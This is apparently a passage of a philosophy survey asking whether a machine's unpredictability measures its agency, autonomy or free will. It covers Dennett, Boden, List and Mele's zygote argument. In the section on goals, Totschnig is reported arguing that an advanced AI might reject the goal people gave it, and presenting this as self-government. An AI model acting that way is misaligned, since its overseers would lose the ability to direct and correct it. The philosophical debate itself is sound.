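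*Expected Creative Surprises* uses a thought experiment to separate this kind of unpredictability from randomness. Yudkowsky imagines estimating how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move in every chess position. A computer then chooses its moves at random, using those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky's expectations about the computer's next move are the same as his expectations about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He is delighted when the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, because it is probably a blunder, but he groans when Kasparov does so, because Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

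The example rules out measuring agency by how surprising each act is, since the two opponents are equally surprising on every move. It also depends on a limitation that Yudkowsky mentions in passing, which is that he has never worked out what his guesses about single moves imply for whole games. Multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of a whole game, and adding the probabilities of the games a player wins gives that player's chance of winning. Someone who did these calculations could not consistently give two opponents the same move probabilities in every position but different chances of winning. Yudkowsky's knowledge of Kasparov's aim and skill makes up for the missing calculations.

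Commenters on both posts looked for the same pattern in things that nobody would call intelligent. One pointed out that we can't calculate how a pinball will bounce but know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another replied that once we know the odds of each bounce, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where it is "trying" to go. By contrast, Yudkowsky could not work out from his guesses about single moves that Kasparov will win. A third commenter observed that under gravity, water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A chess player who sacrifices a queen to win the game accepts a temporary setback of this kind.

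Another commenter noted that an opponent who plays at random fits the pattern too, because he reliably loses. Like a tossed coin, he does not adjust his moves to achieve any goal. If the rules changed so that the player who was checkmated won, Kasparov would play very differently, but the random player would play the same way.

The most useful comment was about thermostats. Someone who sets one to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter thought that the temperature stays the same because the thermostat's actions vary with the circumstances, and that we can't foresee the actions because we can't foresee the circumstances. If so, the unpredictability is incidental. A person who had a perfect weather forecast and knew how many people would be in the room at any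 time could predict every switch of the heating, and the thermostat would still keep the room at 20°C.

The chess example partly reconciles Turing with Dennett. A strong move that the programmer did not foresee is both unexpected and apparently planned, a combination that Turing thought tempts us to imagine intelligence. In a 1960 warning that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener likewise said that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies", and a strategy is a means to an end. But Turing also thought that the temptation fades once we can explain and predict what a machine does. Dennett has to say whether anything else would disappear with it.

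### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick put this problem to Dennett as a thought experiment. Suppose Martians arrive on Earth who are so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a cloud of subatomic particles and can calculate, days in advance, what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing share index. They never need to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. If being a believer means being predictable by the intentional stance, we seem to be believers only for observers who are not intelligent enough to predict us from physics.

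Dennett's 1971 paper is open to this objection because it describes a thing as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies someone uses to predict it. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage that reading. He found it intolerable that something might be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He answered that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed if we did is an objective fact.

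Dennett supports this with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Dennett says that if the Martians do not see this, they have missed a "real pattern" in the world.

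He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask the caller to pick up some wine on the way home, since the boss is coming to dinner. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. It can't understand how the human got the answer from so little information.

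A cleverer Martian might also calculate all the alternatives, including what the broker would have done if his telephone had been broken. The results would include the fact that the broker finds another telephone when the first one fails. The pattern is therefore still a true summary of the results, even if, as a critic could say, we need it only because our minds are too small to hold the full list.

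The Martians also create a difficulty for Dennett's treatment of the lectern. He excludes it because ascribing desires to it tells us nothing we did not already know, but ascribing desires to us would tell the Martians nothing new either. If being a believer is an objective matter, the test cannot be whether the observer learns anything. A better test is what happens when circumstances change. If someone pushes the lectern across the room, it does nothing to return to where it supposedly wanted to stay, whereas a broker whose call is cut off usually rings back. Researchers have since tried to express this kind of comparison mathematically.

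A programmer who could derive all her chess engine's moves in advance would be in the Martians' position. On Dennett's view, her foresight would not make the engine any less an agent. If she changed the visitor's last move and repeated the calculation, she would usually get a different reply that also helped the engine to win. She could correctly describe the engine both as following its program and as trying to win. Likewise, the iPod's owner could not make it an agent by failing to understand it. If he kept skipping Fugazi, the shuffle would do nothing to make sure he heard the band, so the desire he ascribed to it would fail the test.

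Dennett's argument answers the worry about foresight better than it answers Hartree and Jefferson, who asked where a machine's behaviour comes from. Dennett says we can treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever their origin. Suppose a machine looks up every move in an enormous book in which a grandmaster has written a good reply to every possible position. We could predict this machine from its goals as successfully as we could predict an engine that works out its own moves. Someone who accepts the source condition will think the grandmaster is the one playing, and Dennett's argument doesn't show that this is wrong.

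### The user's level and the designer's

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed an account of agency that depends openly on how we describe a system. A *level of abstraction* is a choice of which features to take into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has these properties:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
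- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus. This is a weaker condition than self-government, and an alarm clock meets it.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a machine counts as adaptable can depend on who is looking. Suppose an email filter gets better at catching junk each time its user corrects it. The user sees the filter treat a message differently from a similar one last week, so it seems to have changed its rules. Its programmer sees one fixed rule, which gives more weight to the words in any message the user marks as junk. At her level, only the stored weights have changed. The filter is therefore adaptable at the user's level but only follows a fixed rule at the programmer's.

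A level of abstraction is different from a state of ignorance, so this is not the result that Dennett found intolerable, although it looks similar. The programmer can set the code aside, describe the filter as its user does, and find the same adaptation. Reading the code does not remove the filter's agency at the user's level, whereas it would if agency depended on her being surprised. The problem is that both descriptions are correct, and we still need a reason to prefer one when we ask whether the filter is an agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter that criticises the proposal, objects that it treats moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular level. Floridi and Sanders's conditions also do not mention goals, so a system could meet all of them without pursuing anything.

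Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that the designer's level matters. They describe an artificial agent as controlled by a table, which the agent may or may not be able to modify. An agent with an unmodifiable table might look much like a person to a user, but the difference is plain at the designer's level. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They also consider agents with modifiable and fully modifiable tables, to ask whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible.

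They reply that the designer's description is preferable because it shows who fixed the rules. But who fixed the rules is a separate question from whether the designer can foresee the machine's behaviour. She may know that a chess engine can't alter its program and still have no idea what it will play next, or she may be able to predict exactly how a simple program will rewrite itself. Their argument is also about moral agency, which requires much more than pursuing goals, so an engine with a fixed program may bear no responsibility for anything and still be trying to win.

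### Desires without rationality

When Dennett predicts a system from its goals, he assumes both that it has beliefs and desires and that it acts rationally on them. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that people can make either assumption without the other. Suppose the battery light comes on in a robotic vacuum cleaner, and two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational. The second thinks it follows a fixed rule of turning towards whichever room it believes contains the docking station. Both predict it will turn towards the kitchen, but only the first has assumed that it is rational.

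The second observer could equally suppose that the robot follows a bad rule. In an example adapted from Datteri, a robot believes that today is laundry day and that if today is Friday, it is laundry day. It concludes that today is Friday. This is a fallacy, since laundry day might also fall on Tuesday, but an observer who knows the rule can predict the mistake. Datteri calls this way of thinking about robots, as machines whose beliefs and desires interact mechanically, a "mentalistic design stance", and suggests that ordinary people may well adopt it, though whether they do is an empirical question.

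People can also assume that a system is rational without ascribing a mind to it. Datteri cites the psychologist John Anderson's *rational analysis*, in which people predict a system's behaviour by working out what would best serve its goal, given its environment and its limited computing power. The method does not describe how the system produces that behaviour. On this approach, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range but need not desire anything.

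Dennett linked beliefs to rationality because knowing a mouse's beliefs does not help us predict what it will do if we can't rule out that it will act utterly stupidly in light of them. Datteri's rules solve that problem differently, but they cover only the situations for which someone has supplied a rule. We can't predict from a rule about turning towards the kitchen what the robot will do if there is a chair in the doorway. If we assume that it is trying sensibly to recharge, we would expect it to go round the chair. But Datteri points out that Dennett declined to say what rationality is, so two people who adopt the intentional stance may expect different actions.

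If Datteri is right, someone who says that a robot "wants" to recharge may be predicting its behaviour much as they would any other appliance's, so the remark is weak evidence that they see it as an agent in Dennett's sense. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, make a related distinction between which mental states people ascribe to robots and whether ascribing them helps people predict what robots do. They found plenty of research on the first question and very little on the second. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, report that laboratory tests have had trouble even establishing when people adopt the intentional stance.

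Datteri's argument weakens the link between ascribing a mind and predicting from goals, but it does not show that we can ascribe goals without assuming any rationality. Datteri allows that an observer might expect a robot always to do the least rational thing, given its desires and beliefs. An observer who expects this of the vacuum cleaner, and thinks it wants to recharge, will predict that it avoids the docking station. An observer who thinks it is perfectly rational and wants to run out of power will predict the same. We can't tell from the robot's behaviour which observer is right. For a desire to help with prediction, the system must have at least some tendency to do what would satisfy that desire, though it may often fail.

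Even infants seem to expect an agent to move in a way that makes sense given its goal. Datteri describes an experiment in which Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a ball that reached its destination by curving round an obstacle. The researchers then took the obstacle away, so the ball no longer needed to curve. The infants were more surprised when it followed the same curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight.

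## Why critics call unpredictability a shallow measure of autonomy

Critics argue that autonomy concerns where behaviour comes from and what regulates it, whereas unpredictability concerns what an observer knows. People who credit a grandmaster with the moves a machine copies from his book are likewise judging by where the moves come from, whether or not the opponent can foresee them.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, develops the first half of this claim. For machines, he takes self-government to mean control over one's own activity, and he compares it to the way a Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. An agent can have such control without controlling everything that affects it. A skilled footballer cannot control the wind, but can allow for it, or even use it, when taking a free kick. The critics' argument then goes as follows:

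1. How autonomous a machine is depends on what produces and regulates its behaviour.
2. How unpredictable it is depends partly on what an observer knows and can calculate.
3. An observer can learn more about a machine while nothing in the machine changes.
4. A machine can therefore become less unpredictable without becoming less autonomous, so its unpredictability does not measure its autonomy.

Bryson's *The Limits of Artificial Agency* reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot's workings more transparent helped people understand it, but also led them to see it as less autonomous and more under human control. Showing people how a robot chooses its actions does not change how it chooses them, so the two impressions of its autonomy cannot both be right.

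Someone could reject the first step of this argument. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in artificial life research or cognitive science, and Azadi treats unpredictability as part of autonomy. Particular cases are useful here because people who define autonomy differently may still agree about them.

### Unpredictable but not autonomous

A random number generator that reads electrical noise is unpredictable even to the engineer who built it, but it does not govern itself or anything else. The same is true of a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end. It obeys exact laws, but its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in how it starts soon lead to large differences in its path. Nobody can measure the start precisely enough to predict that path for long. Boden correctly cites chaotic processes to show that a deterministic system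 can be unpredictable, but this unpredictability does not make the pendulum any more autonomous.

Turing described a subtler case in his 1950 paper, while answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. He replied that people might still obey laws of behaviour that nobody has discovered. To show how hard such laws can be to find, he described a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone, even an observer with a thousand years, to learn enough from these outputs to predict the response to an untried number.

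Turing's program pursues no goals and only applies a fixed rule, so its users' inability to predict its replies doesn't show that it governs itself. But Turing could have worked out any reply from the code, so his example doesn't settle whether a machine is autonomous if its programmer can't predict it, which is the standard that Abramson's epistemic-limitation condition uses. The noise generator and the pendulum are counterexamples to that claim too, since nobody can predict them even with a complete account of how they work.

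Faults also surprise programmers. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which a properly working machine produces a false statement, for example by generalising wrongly from past cases. A burnt-out valve and a wrong generalisation may surprise the programmer equally, but only the generalisation could be something the machine worked out for itself.

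A defender of unpredictability could follow the Lovelace Test in counting only surprises that come from a repeatable process, and could add that the machine must have learned this process. Wheeler describes a case that meets both conditions. Szegedy and colleagues trained a neural network to tell images of cars from other images. When they altered some of the car images too slightly for people to notice, the network classified them as not being cars. Hardly anyone would have expected this mistake, and it came from what the network had learned. Wheeler concludes that such networks may divide up the world differently from us. We therefore have good reason to be careful about letting them drive cars, but the case gives us no reason to think that they govern themselves.

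### Autonomous but predictable

Suppose the police offer a woman money to betray a friend. Everyone who knows her expects her to refuse, and she does. Her refusal is fully her own because it follows from what she cares about. If she had accepted, her friends would have wondered whether someone had threatened or drugged her, so the surprising act would have been evidence against her autonomy.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but the choice is still his. He also discusses Martin Luther, who allegedly told the Church authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett thought that Luther acted freely even though he could not have done otherwise. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. On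 both views, Luther's choice would have been just as free if everyone had known in advance what he would say.

A defender can fairly reply that these people's friends predict them from their values, not from the wiring of their brains. The examples show that autonomy is compatible with goal-based prediction, but the defender may only want to rule out design-based prediction. The defender will find it harder to explain why the method of prediction should matter. If a neuroscientist had also foreseen the woman's refusal from a brain scan, the woman would still have refused for her friend's sake. The case may seem different if the neuroscientist had also given her those values, but then the worry is about manipulation.

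Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, suggests why people value unpredictability. He sees autonomy as the ability to control oneself, and people who want to keep it must stop others from controlling them. To do this, they need to keep some of their thoughts private, much as a poker player needs to hide her cards. Dennett thinks many people have inflated this sensible concern into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which he says the kind of free will worth wanting does not require.

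Wheeler adds that agents sometimes leave a decision to chance so that a competitor cannot predict it. A footballer might toss a coin before a match to decide where to aim a penalty. The goalkeeper then cannot predict the shot, but the coin is not autonomous, whereas the player is, because she saw the advantage of using it.

### Boden's three aspects of control

Critics propose the source condition instead. Its difficult part is the requirement that behaviour come from the system "in the right way". This requirement must allow for outside influences on the system's behaviour. As List points out, nobody controls everything that formed their personality, so a condition that ruled out such influences would exclude human beings too.

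Boden offers a more practical standard, which treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on three aspects of control. She uses it to reconcile two intuitions that seem to conflict. One is that a creature lacks autonomy if its surroundings determine what it does. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant whose erratic path results from simple reactions to each obstacle on the ground. The other is that a robot is a mere puppet if it follows a plan that someone else put inside it.

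The first is how far the system's own history shapes its responses. If two identical delivery robots start work in different hospitals, then after a year one might avoid a corridor that is crowded at lunchtime, while the other might have learned to wait for a slow lift. An engineer who knows only their original program will find them harder to predict than on their first day, but a porter who has worked beside one all year will find it easier to predict, because it used to try routes almost at random and now has habits.

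The second aspect is how far the system, rather than a designer, generated its controlling mechanisms. Boden's example is Boids, a simulation of birds in which each bird follows three simple rules about its distance from its neighbours, its speed and its position. Together the birds form a flock that divides around obstacles and closes up again, although none of the rules is about flocks. Researchers often fail to foresee such results when they write the rules. Boden also describes simulated insects whose "brains" evolved to suit a task. When an insect did not need its whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for vision. If the task was simple enough, the network might also lose its links to one of the eyes.

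Self-generated mechanisms tend to surprise designers, at least at first. But anyone who has watched the Boids flocking simulation for a few minutes can predict that the flock will close up again after passing the next obstacle. Wheeler warns that self-organisation cannot be sufficient for autonomy, because slime moulds and some chemical reactions exhibit it too.

Boden's third aspect of autonomy is how far a system can reflect on its own mechanisms and selectively change them. Suppose a man notices that he always gives in to salespeople and resolves to stop. A salesperson who expects him to give in will now be wrong. But if he adopts a rule of never buying anything on a first visit, he may become more predictable than before. Boden connects this kind of self-control with creativity, in which people change how they think and have ideas they could not have had before. She thinks such creativity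 cannot be predicted beforehand or fully explained afterwards, so reflection can also make people much harder to predict.

Wheeler thinks that full autonomy also requires the agent to arrive at its own *life-plan* and revise it in light of experience and evidence. He admits that this raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether making one requires consciousness. He suggests starting with the smaller question of whether an AI system could take on new values and desires as it learns. Niker and colleagues argue that human brains do this by a form of Bayesian inference, a method AI researchers already use to update probabilities on new evidence.

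How a life-plan affects foreseeability depends on how far ahead the observer looks. A medical student's friends can be fairly sure that she will turn up for next week's exam, but if she is free to revise her plans, nobody can be sure what she will be doing in thirty years.

All four features can make behaviour harder to foresee, but none of them has to. So autonomous agents are often unpredictable, but unpredictability has many other causes, and some autonomous agents are predictable. If we ranked agents by how unpredictable they were, Simon's ant might come out above the woman who would not betray her friend. Nobody could predict the ant's next turn without a map of every pebble, but it has little control of the kind that Boden describes.

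### List on free will in AI systems

List argues that we should not ask whether an AI system is unpredictable when we want to know whether it has free will. He names Krausová and Hazan (2013) and Sanchis (2018) as authors who do relate free will to unpredictability, and replies that it is neither required nor even helpful. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
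- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The second condition seems to rule out any deterministic program. List replies that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose a self-driving taxi can reach the station by either of two roads. A complete description of its circuits determines which one it will take, but a description of only its destination and its information about the traffic leaves both open, because some of the circuit states that fit that description lead to one road and some to the other. List holds that explanations of what agents do belong at this higher level.

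Having open options is different from being unpredictable, because an option can be open even if everyone knows that the agent won't choose it. For example, wine is on the menu whenever List goes to a restaurant, but his friends know he won't order it. The two may look the same in the taxi's case, since a passenger who knows only the taxi's destination and what information it has can't be certain which road it will take.

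The condition of causal control helps explain why List thinks unpredictability is unhelpful. When he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention controls the action if his arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. A robot whose arm jerked unpredictably whatever it "intended" would fail this test. Passing the test makes a robot easier to predict, at least for someone who knows what it intends.

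List is less strict about what observers know when he turns to simple machines. He denies free will to chess computers and thermostats, which seem to make choices, because we can explain their behaviour equally well without mentioning choice. To explain a chess computer's moves, we need only state a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board. But he adds that if an AI system were so complex that such explanations were practically infeasible, we could credit it with free will, as we do people. By this standard, Nozick's Martians, who can explain everything we do from physics, would seem to have no reason to credit us with free will.

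This only partly supports the defender of unpredictability, because List's test depends on whether a non-agential explanation is feasible, not on whether anyone can predict the system. Even if nobody knows a chess computer's next move without running its program, the program still explains the move. Complexity would not be enough either, because describing the system as an agent must explain what it does, and describing a hurricane as an agent does not explain what the hurricane does. List also allows that the success of an agential explanation may only be evidence of a capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On that reading, we still have free will even though the Martians have overlooked some evidence of it.

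### Who chooses the goals

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds it odd that engineers call a machine autonomous when it has only operational autonomy and its purpose is fixed. Philosophers usually use the word to mean self-government, or what Kant called giving oneself the law. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, doubts that even the engineers' sense fits the way people develop such machines. When a system runs into an error, its developers take it back, repair it and restart it, so they are partly responsible for its competence. Tollon suggests asking instead where the system's behaviour comes from and how it might be independent of its designers.

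Many writers on AI believe that a rational machine could never be autonomous in Kant's sense, because it would judge every possible action by its final goal, and giving up that goal would be a bad way to achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that pursues its goal of making paper clips until it has turned the whole universe into them.

Totschnig objects, first, that a machine's understanding of its goal will change as it learns. Borrowing an example from Petersen, he asks whether something shaped like a paper clip would still count as one after the machine had used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. Because we can't predict how a learning machine will come to see the world, it may pursue even an unchanged goal in highly unexpected ways. He also objects that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals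 need some justification, and might therefore reject the one it had been given.

Totschnig treats unexpected behaviour as a likely result of full autonomy, not as its definition. He comes close to confusing the two when he says that reinterpreting a given goal should count as full autonomy "for all practical purposes". A machine could interpret its goal in a way that surprises its designers without having chosen that goal.

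The objection about justification does not depend on surprise. Totschnig is sure that a general AI would not pursue just any goal that people gave it, and he calls the fear of a paper-clip machine unfounded. His opponents can reply that a machine might fully understand that its goal had no justification and still not care. But if Totschnig is right, rejecting its original goal would be the clearest act of self-government such a machine could perform, and he has already predicted that act.

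Formosa and colleagues apply a similar standard to current AI systems and conclude that they are not autonomous, however complex their behaviour. In their view, full autonomy requires *authenticity*, meaning that an agent's values are its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression, and *competency*, which includes the ability to reflect critically on those values and revise them. They compare current systems to people raised under severe oppression, because the systems have "values" that others imposed and that the systems cannot question. A language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself", but they think it has no capacity for self-respect.

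These critics also deny that language models have basic agency, although they grant it to a bacterium that swims towards food and away from harmful substances. A bacterium in sugary water is much easier to predict than a chatbot, so unpredictability is clearly not their standard. But it is not obvious that they apply their standard fairly, because the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. They would answer that the bacterium continually adjusts itself to stay alive, whereas a language model relies on static data and cannot learn from experience as it happens. This claim is about particular machines and could become false as engineers build different ones.

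Bryson similarly concludes that AI companions are "by no means autonomous", because they combine a model derived from human culture, guardrails designed by developers, stored information about the user, and whatever the user types. Much of a companion's behaviour does come from outside sources, but people's behaviour is also heavily shaped by their culture, their upbringing and the people around them. To show that companions lack autonomy, Bryson would also need to show that they do too little of their own with these materials.

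### What surprise can show when nobody can look inside

The critics' argument is easiest to apply when we know where a machine's behaviour comes from, and often we do not. Defenders of unpredictability therefore have a better reply if they treat surprise as evidence of autonomy rather than claim that autonomy consists in it. When a programmer can't see inside her machine, her surprise, like a teacher's at a pupil's answer, may be her only evidence that the behaviour is the machine's own.

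How well surprise indicates autonomy depends on what else could cause it. Suppose an engineer tests 100 machines, half of which follow scripts she wrote and half of which have learned their own methods. Bugs cause 10% of the scripted machines to surprise her, and 60% of the learners surprise her. That makes 35 surprising machines, 30 of them learners, so a machine that surprises her has an 86% chance of being a learner, up from 50% before the test. Now add 100 machines that run on random noise, all of which surprise her. A machine's chance of being a learner is then 25% before the test and falls to 22% if it surprises her.

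The engineer can do better, without opening any of the machines, by blocking a machine's usual route to a target, or moving the target, and seeing whether it finds another way. The noise-driven machines will mostly fail. A learner may pass, and so may a machine with a very thorough script. Surprise is most useful here, because if a machine passes by a method she could not have derived from its design, she has some reason to think the method did not come from her. The defender is therefore right that failing to predict a machine's behaviour from its design can be evidence, but wrong to suggest that an outside observer has no other evidence.

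Researchers can now also see part of what happens inside some models. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that language models had learned representations of space and time. These representations held up when the researchers reworded the prompts, and they covered different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks, in a unified way. Some individual neurons reliably encoded locations or dates. This is direct evidence of something like beliefs about the world, and it does not depend on anyone failing to predict the models. However, it does not show whether a model can form or revise its own aims. If researchers found a state that seemed to represent a goal, they could apply List's test of causal control by changing that state and checking whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

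Being able to look inside a machine doesn't guarantee understanding it. Karl Sims could inspect his image-breeding program but had trouble understanding what it did. Boden thinks this was partly because the program made several changes in each generation. If Sims had allowed only one change at a time and studied the effects systematically, he could have worked out what was happening. Until researchers have done such work on a model, its programmers' failure to predict its behaviour is still some evidence about where that behaviour comes from.

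A machine's behaviour may become easier to predict as the evidence for its autonomy grows. Suppose researchers discover that a model has formed an aim nobody gave it, and they learn to forecast its behaviour by reading that aim from its internal states. The model will surprise them less, but they will have much better grounds for saying that its behaviour is its own. A defender of the measure who relied on surprise only for lack of anything better can accept this. Someone who thinks unpredictability is part of autonomy would have to say that the model became less autonomous as the researchers learned to read it.

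## Whether a programmer's foresight takes agency away from the machine

A programmer's foresight seems to threaten a machine's agency more than researchers' ability to read a model's aims does. The researchers only observe the model, but the programmer built the machine, and may have built it as she did because of what it would do. People often infer that if she foresaw the machine's behaviour, the act was really hers, and that if nobody foresaw it, the act was the machine's own.

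### Diana and the zygote

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes an extreme version of the first situation. He imagines a deterministic universe, in which the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, and works out that if she assembles a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Thirty years later, he does. Mele doesn't specify the act, so we can suppose that Ernie steals from his employer and the firm collapses, as Diana wished.

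Nobody forces Ernie to steal. He is healthy, self-controlled and well informed, and he steals because he has thought about it and judged it best. By the standards of many *compatibilists*, who believe that people can be free in a deterministic universe, he acts freely. Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything.
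2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his origin does not differ significantly from that of any ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

To support the second step, Mele imagines another universe where blind forces put together an identical zygote and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say over his origin in either universe.

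The first step relies more on intuition. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, notes that Mele expected defenders of the zygote argument to compare Ernie to a robot whose designers program its responses. Anyone who then used the argument to show that programmed robots are unfree would be reasoning in a circle. Mele is undecided about the first step and so does not endorse the conclusion. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument.

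### What Diana contributes

Diana foresees the theft, intends it and helps to cause it. Suppose instead that Mary conceives Ernie in the usual way, and Diana only calculates how his life will go. Her calculation doesn't affect his life, so if he would have been responsible for the theft without it, he is still responsible.

Todd's *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* gives Diana's foresight a larger role. Todd asks why, if Diana really gave Ernie free will, she isn't worried that he won't use it as she would like. He takes her lack of worry as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. List's friends are not worried that List will order wine, yet on his account he still could. But they rely on knowing his character, whereas Diana worked out what Ernie would do before he had a character. Even so, if Ernie cannot do otherwise, that is because the past and the laws of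 nature leave him no alternative, which would be true even if Diana had never done the calculation.

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object that even if determinism is true, perfect prediction is impossible in any world with laws like ours. If they are right, no designer inside such a world could do what Diana does. But programmers can sometimes come close. If a chess engine uses no randomness, its programmer can run a copy on the same positions beforehand and see what it will play.

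We can also vary Diana's intention. Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* begins with a couple, John and Mary, who have a child, Ernie, because their contraception fails. Fischer, a compatibilist, is inclined to hold Ernie responsible for what he does as an adult. He then changes what the parents had in mind. In one version they want a baby, and in another they want a baby of a very specific kind. In a third, they choose when to conceive because they believe the timing will ensure that Ernie performs a particular act thirty years later, and they intend that act. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility. He argues that if the parents' intentions are irrelevant, so are Diana's.

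In another of Fischer's cases, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic assigns a zygote to Mary rather than to another woman, and a robot with no goals implants it. Fischer then changes the case so that Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie's future, slips into the clinic and implants the same zygote herself. He cannot see why this would affect Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. But he admits that someone who starts with Diana's case, and finds it obvious that Ernie is not responsible there, can conclude the same about the robot's case, and he calls this a stalemate.

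Kearns describes a version in which Diana can't be sure that her plan will work, because every few seconds there is a small chance that Ernie will become incapacitated. He never does, and he performs every act she planned. De Marco and Cyr say in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that the manipulated person in such cases still intuitively lacks responsibility, though Kearns finds this far from obvious in Ernie's case. Either way, it would be strange if Ernie's responsibility depended on whether Diana was certain or only nearly certain.

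De Marco and Cyr also discuss a case with no designer. An electromagnetic storm changes the values of a kind woman, Natalie, while she sleeps, and the next day, after deliberating, she kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses Natalie must do so for some reason other than a designer's foresight or intention. Her case differs slightly from Ernie's, because the storm replaced values she already had. But it shows that how people acquire their values can trouble us even when nobody planned it.

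Kearns considers three explanations of why Ernie might be unfree: earlier events determined his acts, Diana manipulated him, or both. If determinism alone explains it, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If manipulation is needed as well, ordinary people whom nobody manipulates may still be free. If manipulation alone is enough, Ernie should also be unfree in the version with chance, but then his situation no longer resembles ordinary determinism. Mickelson's explanation is that Ernie did not create himself. None of these explanations mentions Diana's foresight, which she needs only in order to carry out her plan.

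A designer might also be able to intervene later. In an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith, and is ready to manipulate him if Jones seems about to back out. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Most people who accept Frankfurt's example conclude that Jones is responsible, even though Black would not have let him do anything else. In the same way, a programmer who could have overridden her robot but left it alone has not made its movements her own, though she may be to blame for failing to stop it.

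### Whether Ernie still acts

The zygote argument is about free will and moral responsibility, which require more than agency. Mele describes Ernie as a man who deliberates and then does what he judges best, so someone could accept the whole argument and still say that Ernie acted when he stole the money, though not freely.

Derk Pereboom's argument of the same kind, about a Professor Plum who kills Ms White, includes a case where this is less clear. Pereboom describes four versions of Plum:

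- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes him reason selfishly enough to decide on the murder.
- Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him in advance to reason selfishly.
- Plum's home and community trained him to reason selfishly.
- Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no relevant difference between each version of the case and the next, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

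In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna goes through the versions in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, who has grown up like anyone else and can feel remorse for what he has done. An open-minded person would not assume that this man is unfree. If the versions do not differ in any way that matters, we should not assume it about the Plum whom the neuroscientists manipulate either. McKenna calls this a "hard-line" reply because it resists the natural judgment that a manipulated person cannot be responsible. Applied to Ernie, it implies that he is as free as anyone else in a deterministic universe. It does not show how free that is, and McKenna claims only that the manipulated Plum is not clearly unfree.

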